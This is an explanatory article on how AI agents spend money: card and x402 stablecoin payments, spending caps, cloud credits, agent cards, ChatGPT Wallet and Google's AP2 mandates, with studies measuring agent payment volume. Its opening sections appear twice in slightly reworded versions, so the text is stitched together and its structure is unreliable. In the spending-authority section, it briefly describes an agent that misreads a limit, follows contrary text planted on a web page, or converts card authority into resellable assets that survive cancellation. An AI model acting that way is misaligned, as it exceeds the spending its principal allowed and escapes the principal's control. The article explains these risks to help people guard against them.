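# Money in the hands of AI agents: spending authority, payment systems and assets

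## Agents, principals and how payments work

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and whose money it first receives. Until recently, agents could compare and recommend products, but a person had to pay. Since 2025, card networks, cloud companies and cryptocurrency firms have been building ways for agents to pay by themselves. Some agents now have a budget or a card number. Others have a wallet of digital tokens, and at least one, the AI-run account Truth Terminal, attracted donations from strangers.

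Suppose a small consultancy asks an agent for a report on delays at Baltic ports. The agent collects the public statistics and drafts most of the text, then finds that the port-by-port figures are in a commercial dataset that costs $40. It also needs to rent a processor for an hour to run a forecast, and it plans to check 2,000 ship records with a service that charges a tenth of a cent per look-up. These sums are small, but an agent that cannot pay them must either wait for a person to pay or finish a worse report.

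The wait can be long because paying is only one of several steps. Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) lists five for buying access to a paid data service in the usual way: open an account, pass an identity check, buy credits or a subscription, manage an access key, and pay. Having a wallet does not always help. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that agents can propose payments, but wallet approval steps still keep them from completing very small ones alone.

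### The dataset: a card payment

A payment rail is a system that moves money between parties, such as a card network, a bank transfer system or a blockchain. A card works well for a $40 dataset, so suppose the consultancy has given the agent a card number with a monthly limit of $200.

The agent enters the number on the seller's checkout page. The seller's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks that the card is active, that $40 fits within the limit and that the purchase does not look like fraud, then approves or declines it within seconds. This step, called authorisation, sets aside $40 of the consultancy's balance or credit, but no money has reached the seller yet.

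Clearing follows, often at the end of the day. The seller's bank submits the final amount, and the network works out what each bank owes the others. The issuing bank then pays the seller's bank, which credits the seller after taking its fees. A payment is settled when the payee has the money and the payment obligation is discharged. Card payments usually settle a day or more after the agent has downloaded the file.

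The consultancy can still dispute the charge with its own bank, often for months afterwards, if the file is empty or the purchase was unauthorised. The bank may then reverse the payment through the network (a chargeback), and the seller may contest the reversal with proof of delivery. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises research that Visa commissioned with the data firm Artemis, acknowledges that these rules fit agents badly. Their deadlines and standards of evidence are meant for disputes over one clear order from a buyer acting at human speed, and there is often no such order when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

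Cards are also too expensive for very small payments. Card fees commonly include a fixed amount per payment, so the fee on a look-up that costs a tenth of a cent would be many times the purchase price. Visa therefore separates consumer-sized purchases, which suit existing card networks, from the very small, frequent payments that one program makes to another.

### The look-ups: a blockchain payment

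A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single computer can rewrite it. The ledger records assets under addresses, much as a bank records deposits under account numbers. Each ordinary address has a private key, a secret number whose holder can sign transfers from that address. The network checks that the signature is valid but has no way to check whether the signer is the owner, an employee, a program or a thief.

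Suppose the consultancy puts $10 for the ship records at an address whose key the agent's software can use. The money is held in a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to hold the value of a currency, here the dollar. A company usually issues the stablecoin and can often freeze it. The balances are stored in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold assets and release them by fixed rules.

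In x402, the protocol behind most of the figures below, the agent requests a record and the service replies with a price. The agent uses the private key to sign an authorisation naming the amount and the payee, then resends its request with the authorisation attached. A relay company, called a facilitator, verifies the signature, broadcasts the payment to the network and pays the network's fee. The computers that maintain the ledger include the payment in a block, the smart contract lowers one balance and raises another, and the service returns the record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) points out that no one reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the broadcast, so there is no step for a bank's confirmation screen or fraud queue.

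The network can still discard a very recent block in favour of a competing one, which would reverse the payments in it. A payment is final once that is no longer a practical possibility. Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, give figures for Ethereum, a large general-purpose blockchain. After two blocks, or about 26 seconds, a reversal is improbable if most of the participating computers are honest. Finality takes about 12.8 minutes, by which time a two-thirds majority of those computers has endorsed the block. A seller of look-ups can reasonably accept a payment after 26 seconds, but someone selling a house for tokens should wait for finality.

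No dispute stage follows. The payee may choose to send a refund, and the stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the tokens, but no bank has a duty to hear the payer's complaint. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain* for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, writes that the funds are gone if the agent makes a mistake.

### Four questions about any grant of money

The consultancy has now given its agent a card number and a wallet. Saying that the agent "has money" in either case leaves open who may spend it, who holds the key, who owns the asset and who can take it back.

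Spending authority is permission for an agent to commit the principal's money within limits while the money stays the principal's. A spending cap is the most the agent may spend per payment or per period, and software outside the agent enforces it. Custody is practical control of the money, which can come from holding a key. With a card, the bank that keeps the account has custody, and the card number is only a way of sending it instructions. Ownership is a legal matter and is not determined by a password or signature. Taking money back covers three powers: revocation ends the agent's power to make further payments, withdrawal takes back the unspent balance the agent holds, and recovery gets back money that has already gone to someone else.

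Three cases without any AI in them show how far the answers can diverge.

| | Who may spend | Who holds the key | Who owns the asset | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company card in an employee's hands | The employee, for business purposes and up to a limit | The issuing bank, which controls the account | The company (on a credit card, the bank lends the money first) | The company can cancel the card at once, but needs a refund or a dispute for past payments |
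| A wallet that a mother fills as a gift to her adult son, keeping a copy of the key | The son | Both of them | The son | The mother has the means but, once the gift is complete, ordinarily no right |
| A stolen wallet | The victim | The thief, and perhaps the victim too | Ordinarily still the victim | The victim has the right but often not the means |

An agent's wallet can resemble any of these. If the consultancy keeps the key and the agent can only request signatures, the wallet is similar to the company card. If outsiders send tokens to an address that the agent's software controls, it is more like the gift, but it is less clear who owns the tokens, because a program may not be able to own anything legally.

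Many businesses don't need to give agents direct control of money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company can keep its cash in one place and give software only the authority to create approved obligations. By contrast, Wu describes the typical autonomous agent on a blockchain as controlling its own wallet, though most deployments also set spending limits and a list of approved actions.

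How large should the limit be? Airre and Lijour treat it as a trade-off. With a small budget B the agent keeps interrupting people for approval, a cost they model as α/B^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. A large budget exposes more money to error or theft, at a cost of λ for each dollar. The principal minimises

α/B^β + λB,

subject to a ceiling on the budget and on the probability of loss. If neither ceiling binds, setting the derivative to zero gives B = (αβ/λ)^(1/(1+β)). With β at 0.5, a doubling of the risk per dollar should cut the budget by about 37%. Nobody has good estimates of α or λ for real agents, so the formula is better at showing what a principal ought to weigh than at producing a number. It also prices only the principal's own exposure. Harm that the agent's spending does to other people would have to enter separately.

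### How widely agents pay

Payments that agents make by card leave no public record, so outsiders cannot count them. x402 payments are recorded on public ledgers. Several groups have counted them, and the results depend heavily on what each group counted.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that the exchange Coinbase built. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The total value is small despite the large number of payments. Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported payments volume of more than $4 trillion for a single quarter. At that rate, Visa processes $44.1 million in about a minute and a half.

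Even the count is weak evidence, because facilitators cover the network fees and a payer can therefore generate payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million came to about $355,583. They traced who had funded each paying wallet and where the money went next, and sorted the payments accordingly:

- 21.2% were fictitious. A wallet paid itself, or the money circled inside a closed group. Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves in a campaign of November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds.
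- 63.8% passed between wallets that a common funder or a telling pattern of addresses linked together. In one cluster 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which returned 98% of its receipts to the original funder.
- 15.0% reached someone outside any cluster that the researchers could identify.

The large middle group is hard to interpret. A company that manages wallets for real customers and tops them up from one account could leave a similar trail, so Ling and colleagues exclude these payments from independent adoption without calling them fake. At most $20.3 million was not provably fictitious, and only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently unconnected payer to a service in the public catalogue. I would not treat the lower figure as a firm minimum, since the tracing may have missed some links between buyers and sellers, but it also leaves out private services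 outside the catalogue, some of which are presumably real.

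## Agents, principals and how payments work

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and whose money it first receives. Until recently, agents could compare products and recommend one, but a person had to pay. Since 2025, card networks, cloud companies and cryptocurrency firms have been building ways for agents to pay by themselves. Some agents now have a budget or a card number, and others have a wallet of digital tokens. At least one, the AI-run account Truth Terminal, attracted donations.

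Suppose a small consultancy asks an agent for a report on delays at Baltic ports. The agent collects the public statistics and drafts most of the text, then finds that the port-by-port figures are in a commercial dataset that costs $40. It also needs an hour on a rented processor to run a forecast, and must check 2,000 ship records with a service that charges a tenth of a cent per look-up. These sums are small, but an agent that cannot pay them must either wait for a person to pay or finish a worse report.

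The wait can be long because paying is only one of several steps. Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) lists five for buying access to a paid data service in the usual way: open an account, pass an identity check, buy credits or a subscription, manage an access key, and pay. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, agents can propose payments from a wallet, but the wallet's approval steps still keep them from making very small ones alone.

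### The dataset: a card payment

A payment rail is a system, such as a card network, bank transfer system or blockchain, that moves money between parties. A card works well for a $40 dataset, so suppose the consultancy has given the agent a card number with a monthly limit of $200.

The agent enters the number on the seller's checkout page. The seller's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks that the card is active, that $40 fits within the limit and that the purchase does not look like fraud, then approves or declines the purchase within seconds. This step, called authorisation, sets aside $40 of the consultancy's balance or credit, but no money has yet reached the seller.

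Clearing follows, often at the end of the day. The seller's bank submits the final amount, and the network works out what each bank owes the others. The issuing bank then pays the seller's bank, which deducts fees and credits the seller. Settlement is the point at which the payee has the money and the payer's obligation ends. Card payments usually settle a day or more after the agent has downloaded the file.

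The consultancy can still dispute the charge with its own bank, in many cases for months afterwards, if it never authorised the purchase or if the file turns out to be empty. The bank may then reverse the payment through the network (a chargeback), and the seller may contest the reversal with proof of delivery. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises research that Visa commissioned with the data firm Artemis, acknowledges that these rules fit agents badly. Their deadlines and standards of evidence depend on the buyer acting at human speed and on there being one clear order to dispute, which may not exist when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

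Cards are also too expensive for very small payments, because card fees commonly include a fixed amount per payment. On a look-up that costs a tenth of a cent, the fee would be many times the purchase price. Visa therefore separates consumer-sized purchases, which suit existing card networks, from the very small and frequent payments that one program makes to another.

### The look-ups: a blockchain payment

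A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. It records assets against addresses, much as a bank records deposits against account numbers. An ordinary address has a private key, a secret number whose holder can sign transfers from that address. A valid signature is enough to authorize a transfer, and the network cannot check whether the signer is the owner, an employee, a program or a thief.

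Suppose the consultancy puts $10 for the ship records at an address whose key the agent's software can use. The money is held as a stablecoin, a token that its issuer intends to hold the value of a currency, in this case the dollar. The issuer, usually a company, can often freeze the tokens. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold assets and release them by fixed rules, keeps track of the balances.

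In x402, the protocol behind most of the figures below, the agent requests a record and the service replies with a price. The agent's software signs an authorisation that names the amount and the payee, then sends the request again with the authorisation attached. A relay company, called the facilitator, verifies the signature, broadcasts the payment to the network and pays the network's fee. The computers that maintain the ledger include the payment in a block, the smart contract lowers the payer's balance and raises the payee's, and the service returns the record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, points out that no one reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the broadcast, so there is no stage for a confirmation screen or a fraud queue.

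A payment can still be reversed just after it is included in a block, because the network can discard a very recent block in favour of a competing one. Finality is the point after which that is no longer a practical possibility. Airre and Lijour, in *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents*, report that on Ethereum, a large general-purpose blockchain, a reversal is improbable after two blocks, or about 26 seconds, if most of the participating computers are honest, and that finality takes about 12.8 minutes, by which time a two-thirds majority has endorsed the block. A seller of look-ups can reasonably accept a payment after 26 seconds, but someone selling a house for tokens should wait for finality.

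The stablecoin payment has no dispute stage. The payee may send a refund and the stablecoin's issuer may freeze the tokens, but no bank has a duty to hear the payer's complaint. Wu (2026) warns in *Where AI meets blockchain*, written for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, that a mistaken transfer cannot be undone.

### Four questions about any grant of money

The consultancy has now given its agent a card number and a wallet. Saying that the agent "has money" in either case does not specify who may spend, who holds the key, who owns the asset or who can take it back.

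Spending authority is an agent's permission to commit the principal's money within limits while the money stays the principal's. A spending cap is the most the agent may spend per payment or per period, and software outside the agent enforces it. Whoever holds the key has custody, meaning practical control of the money. With a card, the bank that keeps the account has that control, and the card number is only a way to send the bank instructions. Ownership is a legal matter that a password or signature doesn't decide. Taking money back covers three powers: revocation ends an agent's power to make further payments, withdrawal of the balance takes back unspent money the agent holds, and recovery gets back money that has already gone to someone else.

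Three cases without any AI in them show how far the answers can diverge.

| | Who may spend | Who holds the key | Who owns the asset | Who can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company card in an employee's hands | The employee, for business purposes and up to a limit | The issuing bank, which controls the account | The company (on a credit card, the bank lends the money first) | The company can cancel the card at once, but needs a refund or a dispute for past payments |
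| A wallet that a mother fills as a gift to her adult son, keeping a copy of the key | The son | Both of them | The son | The mother has the means but, once the gift is complete, ordinarily no right |
| A stolen wallet | The victim | The thief, and perhaps the victim too | Ordinarily still the victim | The victim has the right but often not the means |

An agent's wallet can resemble any of these. If the consultancy keeps the key and the agent can only request signatures, the wallet is much like the company card. If outsiders send tokens to an address that the agent's software controls, it is more like the gift, but it is not obvious who owns the tokens, since a program may not be able to own anything in law.

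Many businesses don't need to go that far. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company can keep its cash in one place and give software only the authority to create approved obligations. By contrast, Wu describes the typical autonomous agent on a blockchain as controlling its own wallet, though most deployments also set spending limits and a list of approved actions.

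How large should the limit be? Airre and Lijour treat it as a trade-off. With a small budget B the agent keeps interrupting people for approval, a cost they model as α/B^β, where β lies between 0 and 1. A large budget exposes more money to loss, at a cost of λ for each dollar. The principal minimises

α/B^β + λB,

subject to ceilings on the budget, on the friction and on the probability of loss. If no ceiling binds, setting the derivative to zero gives B = (αβ/λ)^(1/(1+β)). With β at 0.5, a doubling of λ should cut the budget by about 37%. The formula is better at showing what a principal ought to weigh than at producing a number, because α and λ are hard to estimate for a real agent. It also prices only the principal's own exposure. Harm that the agent's spending does to other people would have to enter separately.

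### How widely agents pay

Payments that agents make by card leave no public record, so outsiders cannot count them. x402 payments are recorded on public ledgers. Several groups have counted these, but their results depend heavily on what each group included.

In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built by the exchange Coinbase, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The total value was small despite the large number of payments. Visa reported a payments volume of more than $4 trillion for a single quarter in its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). At that rate, it handles $44.1 million in about a minute and a half.

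Even the number of payments is weak evidence, because facilitators cover the network fees and a payer can generate payments almost for free. Ling and colleagues estimate that about $355,583 in fees would reproduce all 136.7 million. They traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the money went next, and classified 21.2% of the payments as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or that the money circled inside a closed group. Three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves, mostly in a November 2025 campaign, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 63.8% of payments passed between wallets linked by a common funder or by a pattern in their addresses. In one such cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of what it received back to the original funder. The remaining 15.0% went to recipients outside any cluster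 the researchers could identify.

Payments between linked wallets are hard to interpret. Ling and colleagues do not count them as independent adoption, but they do not call them fake either, because a company that manages wallets for real customers and tops them up from one account could leave a similar trail. At most $20.3 million in payments was not provably fictitious, and only $187,861 could be shown to have gone from an apparently unconnected payer to a service in the public catalogue. The lower figure could be too high, because the tracing may have missed some links between buyers and sellers, or too low, because it excludes payments to private services outside the catalogue, which may also be real.

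Hodge added two more blockchains, Solana and Polygon, and counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Some of that still came from ordinary scheduled scripts, which leave the same record as an AI agent. Hodge therefore used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The permissive test accepted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public registry of agents or to buy from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the $25.6 million under the permissive test and 0.6% under the strict one, or roughly $1.9 million and $150,000 over sixteen months. Under both tests, a payer that repeats one price counts as a script. Hodge acknowledges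 that many agents may also repeat one price, so even the higher figure could be too low.

Visa and Artemis report 109.6 million payments totalling $15.0 million up to 21 April 2026, after removing the wash and test activity they could identify. Their filter looks much looser than that of Ling and colleagues, who could place only 20.5 million payments on Base outside a cluster. Visa's page also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* gives a later figure from the same partnership and reports that roughly 4,000 wallets account for about 90% of the spending.

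Some published dollar totals are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 18.3 million payments worth $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026, but 88% of that value went through one contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. The count included every payment with the type of signature x402 uses, which other programs also use. Two loops made up most of the small payments. One wallet on Base had paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, and on Polygon a few hundred addresses cycled 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent. Outside those loops, Bitquery found about 2.2 million agent-type payments a month. It identified them by size and destination, but a ledger does not record whether an AI model controls a wallet.

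Some evidence points to more regular use. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* reports findings from the analysis firm Chainalysis on wallets that had made payments on at least two days. Of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports from the same research that the median time between funding a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. People now seem to set up wallets specifically to make these payments. Chainalysis interprets the repeat funding as a sign of use beyond one-off trials, but an operator that keeps refilling its own wallets would produce the same pattern.

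Vendors' claims need the same care. In COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı*, the founder of the payments company t54.ai says its service has handled more than 10 million agent payments on another blockchain, the XRP Ledger. On Base, Ling and colleagues found that only 0.9% of the 29.5 million payments in the cluster around t54 reached anyone outside it. That is a reason to ask who the buyers on the XRP Ledger were, though it does not refute a claim about a different network. *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026) cites a McKinsey forecast that agents could mediate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of global consumer commerce by 2030, but a person may still pay for a purchase that an agent mediates.

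## Budgets, cloud credits, cards and signed mandates

The consultancy's $200 card gives its agent spending authority, but the $10 of stablecoins gives it more control, because the agent's software can sign a transfer without anyone else's agreement.

An exact definition has to include both the limits and the party that applies them. Suppose the consultancy permits payments of at most c dollars each and C dollars a month, to sellers on a list M, until a date T. The agent has spent S dollars so far this month and asks at time t to pay x dollars to seller m. Software outside the agent approves the payment only if

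x ≤ c, S + x ≤ C, m is on M, and t ≤ T.

An agent has spending authority if it can start payments, its requests must pass a check of this kind before money moves, and the principal can tighten or cancel the terms. An agent that alone holds the key to an ordinary blockchain address faces no such check. An instruction such as "never spend more than $50" does not count as a cap, because nothing blocks a larger payment if the model misreads the instruction, loses track of it during a long task or follows contrary text on a web page.

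After buying the $40 dataset, the consultancy's agent can spend at most $160 more this month, however badly it behaves. But the $200 cap resets each month, so if nobody reads the statements, the agent could spend $600 in three months. Total spending is limited only if the agent's spending authority also has an end date.

An agent cannot save up unused spending authority, because that authority lapses when the principal cancels it. But an agent allowed to buy gift cards, tokens or easily resold goods can use its card limit to acquire assets that remain after the card is cancelled. Restricting which sellers the agent can buy from is therefore as important as capping how much it can spend.

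### Budget lines and cloud credits

The most restrictive form is a budget line, the amount a company allows to be spent for a particular purpose. The agent fills in a purchase order, the finance system checks it against the remaining budget, and an employee or a scheduled program pays the seller. The agent never handles a card number or an access key, so a thief who breaks into it finds no payment credentials to steal. The drawback is delay, because a seller that wants payment before delivery must wait for the company's next payment run.

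The port report also needs an hour on a rented processor. Companies usually buy computing through an account with a cloud provider. A prepaid account holds credits, which are deducted as the agent uses the provider's machines. A metered account has no balance. The provider records usage and sends a bill, typically every month.

Credits are denominated in dollars but carry restrictions that dollars do not. OpenAI's *Service Credit Terms* make prepaid credits non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, and unused credits generally expire after a year. Under the terms, the balance is not a bank account, a digital wallet or a stored-value account. The terms also prohibit transferring, selling, gifting or trading credits, and attempting to do so can lead to revocation.

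Cloud credits do not work as cash because each one is an entry in a single seller's records, a promise to supply that seller's services. Nobody else has to accept it, and it can be transferred only if the seller changes those records. An agent with $500 in credits cannot use them to pay a data broker or another agent. The agent could still use them to run a job for someone else, so a ban on transferring credits doesn't guarantee that only the principal benefits.

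The refund rule also applies to the principal. If the consultancy loads $500 and the agent uses $40, the consultancy can delete the agent's access key at once, but under terms like these it generally cannot get the other $460 back in cash. It can only use the remaining credits itself before they expire.

A provider controls both the records and the machines, so it can suspend an account by refusing the next request or shutting down the rented processors. The customer can dispute the contract only afterwards. The provider, as well as the principal, can therefore stop an agent that depends on credits. No provider has this power over a blockchain wallet with an ordinary key, although some stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens.

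A budget alert doesn't stop spending by itself. It notifies someone that usage has passed a set figure, and the machines keep running until a person or a program acts on it. The alert can also be late, because usage data can take time to reach the billing system. Suppose an agent starts 50 processors at $3 an hour each. If the alert arrives six hours after the limit is passed, and nobody reads it for another eight, the bill has grown by $2,100. A quota works better because the provider refuses any request above it. With a quota of four such processors, the agent can run up at most $8,640 in a 30-day month. A prepaid balance also stops spending if the provider cuts service at zero, but not if the account refills automatically from a card.

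Used computing time cannot be returned. Once a processor has run for an hour, the provider has used the electricity and cannot sell that hour to anyone else. The provider may refund the price as a courtesy or under a contract, but the agent keeps whatever it computed.

### Cards with a cap and a list of sellers

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for a particular use and links to a real account. The issuer can attach rules to the number and decline any payment that breaks them. The consultancy might limit spending to $200 a month and $50 per payment, and allow payments only to sellers of data and software.

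Mastercard and Visa announced their first programmes for agents in April 2025. According to BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*, Mastercard registers an agent before it can buy anything, gives it a substitute for the 16-digit card number, and lets the cardholder set purchase limits and allowed categories. An unfamiliar or suspicious purchase may require a fingerprint or a similar check.

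The substitute number is a token, which a payment network can match to the real card and refuse outside its intended use. Visa describes the tokens in its partnership with OpenAI as bound to specific agents and use cases, which should make a copied token much less useful to a thief than a copied card number. When the partnership was announced in June 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that cardholders would be able to cap spending, restrict the types of merchant and require sign-off for certain purchases. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* noted that Visa has more than 175 million merchant locations, but that the partnership had no product or launch date.

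Similar cards could also pay for computing. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents might eventually buy more model use, data services and other tools by themselves, within limits the user sets. A cap on the card would limit the cost, but any money the agent spent would immediately become computing time.

Fortune (2026) reported that banks worry about such purchases because a customer may overspend, the agent may buy the wrong item, or the customer may later deny having authorised the payment. A spending cap addresses only overspending. The payment request sent to the issuing bank normally includes the amount, the seller and the seller's line of business, but not the items bought. If the consultancy's agent buys a $40 map of the wrong sea from a permitted seller, the bank therefore has no rule for declining the purchase.

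### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its personal agents, which it calls dots. It built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet lets an agent charge the user's card but holds no money itself.

Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes the steps of a purchase. The user adds a card through a secure form, and the bank may ask for a one-time verification. The agent finds a product and prepares the seller's checkout page. The user then gets a prompt showing the merchant, items, total and chosen card, and approves the purchase with a face scan or fingerprint. The card network issues a single-use token only after this approval. The token has its own number, security code and expiry date, and the agent uses it to pay. The charge goes to the real card, which keeps its rewards and its protections for eligible disputes,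 according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026).

Press reports disagree about how much freedom the agent has. Business Today wrote that users can set spending limits and authorise some recurring purchases, but also that each purchase needs explicit approval. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* says OpenAI expects to offer controls for spending limits, categories and time periods later. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) likewise reports that the first release requires individual authorisation for every purchase. The account in which these controls come later fits the rest of the evidence better. At launch, then, the agent has almost no standing authority. It proposes a purchase, and the user's approval covers only that payment.

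Requiring approval limits what a faulty agent can spend, provided that the user reads the prompt. The user also has to be available, so the wallet would not let the consultancy's agent buy a dataset at three in the morning. CIOL points out that even after approving a purchase, the user still needs the merchant's confirmation that the order went through.

The order may well fail. Help Net Security reports that some websites may block agents unintentionally and that fraud systems may decline genuine purchases. OpenAI has asked sellers to recognise Web Bot Auth, in which bots sign their requests so that websites can verify who sent them. Other sellers refuse agents on purpose, including Delta, United Airlines and Amazon, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI has started by offering access only to adult Pro subscribers in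 the United States who hold eligible US cards.

### The payment token of OpenAI and Stripe

ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at purchases. The first was Instant Checkout, a buy button inside ChatGPT that OpenAI launched with the payments company Stripe in September 2025. Fortune reports that merchants objected to a 4% transaction fee, and The Next Web calls the product a flop. Other sellers and assistants can still use the rules behind Instant Checkout, called the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP).

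ACP also relies on a token. After the buyer confirms an order, Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token, which works for one merchant and one cart total. ChatGPT can use it to start the payment but never handles the buyer's card details. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the part of ACP that covers payment, makes the token single-use and gives it a maximum amount and an expiry. The merchant's payment company charges the card, and the merchant remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks.

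A token of this kind limits the damage from theft. If it was issued for a $112 order at one shop, it should be useless at another shop or for a larger sum. But the token doesn't record why the agent made the purchase or what the buyer had asked for. Under ACP, the merchant keeps the authoritative version of the checkout, and the company that runs the assistant keeps the conversation.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

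Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built around the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy and on what conditions. A separate system, such as a card network, moves the money. AP2's sample programs cover cards and x402 payments.

Google published version 0.1 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and version 0.2 in April 2026, and passed standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login security. Articles about the first version describe intent mandates and cart mandates. For version 0.2, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a checkout mandate, which tells the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase.

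Besides the shopping agent and the shop, three parties have duties. The credential provider holds the user's payment methods and issues tokens. The payment processor charges the card for the shop. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. It must run on ordinary fixed code, with no language model. One company may have several of these roles.

With the person present, a purchase takes seven steps:

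1. The shopping agent puts together a cart, and the shop signs the final checkout with its items and price.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and picks one.
3. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the signed checkout, which is a short code computed from its contents. Any change to the checkout would produce a different hash.
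4. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check, and then signs them.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the checkout it signed, then asks its processor for payment.
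7. The processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each sign a receipt.

The signature in step 4 can come from the user's own key or from a key belonging to the company behind the assistant. In the second case, it shows that the company vouches for the user's approval. If the user denies having approved anything, the signature cannot prove which of them is right.

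According to the documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mandate flow when the user is present, because the user sees the final cart anyway. Open mandates matter more because they let the agent buy after the user has left.

If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, they approve conditions in advance. The agent first repeats back its understanding of the user's request. The trusted surface then signs an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Both include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them. (Anyone may know a public key and use it to verify signatures made with the matching private key.) When the agent later finds a suitable purchase, it gets the shop's signed checkout and signs the closed mandates with its private key. The shop and the credential provider receive the open and closed versions together and check that the purchase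 meets the user's conditions. If the shop is unsure, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase in person.

### Running shoes under $120 by Friday

Ana tells her AI agent to buy running shoes for less than $120 by Friday, then goes to work. The agent has to turn her request into conditions that software can check.

AP2 defines two conditions for a checkout mandate, a list of acceptable merchants and a list of acceptable items. The item list contains product numbers, so "running shoes" is too vague. The agent selects three models in Ana's size and two shops that sell them. The payment mandate has a price range in cents, so "less than $120" becomes a maximum of 11,999. Both mandates expire at midnight on Friday.

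Ana reads these conditions on the trusted surface and approves them. On Wednesday the price of one of the three models drops to $112, including delivery. The agent fills a cart, the shop signs the checkout, the agent signs the closed mandates, and the payment goes through while Ana is in a meeting.

| Party | What it signs | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, through the trusted surface | The two open mandates, with her own key or her assistant company's | The three models, the two shops, the $119.99 maximum and the expiry |
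| Shopping agent | The two closed mandates for the $112 pair | The whole task and the payment token, but not the real card number |
| Shop | The checkout and the checkout receipt | The order, the conditions relevant to it and the payment token |
| Credential provider | Any error notice if it rejects the payment mandate | The payment, its conditions and the hash of the checkout |
| Payment processor | The payment receipt | The token, the amount and proof that the token belongs to this checkout |

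The division keeps some information from each party. The shop's mandate lists shoes and merchants but not Ana's maximum, which the shop could otherwise use to raise its price to $119. The separation is imperfect because the token that passes through the shop may contain the payment mandate.

Several errors should stop the purchase. If the checkout comes to $135, the credential provider issues no token because the total exceeds the maximum. If the shop changes the cart after Ana's agent has signed, the hashes no longer match. The mandates will have expired by Saturday, and another agent cannot use them without the right key.

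The wrong model is a harder case because the shop, which profits from the sale, is also responsible for checking the product against Ana's list. If the shop skips the check, the credential provider won't notice, because it sees the payment but not the list of shoes. Ana could use the signed evidence to dispute the purchase, but only after getting the wrong shoes.

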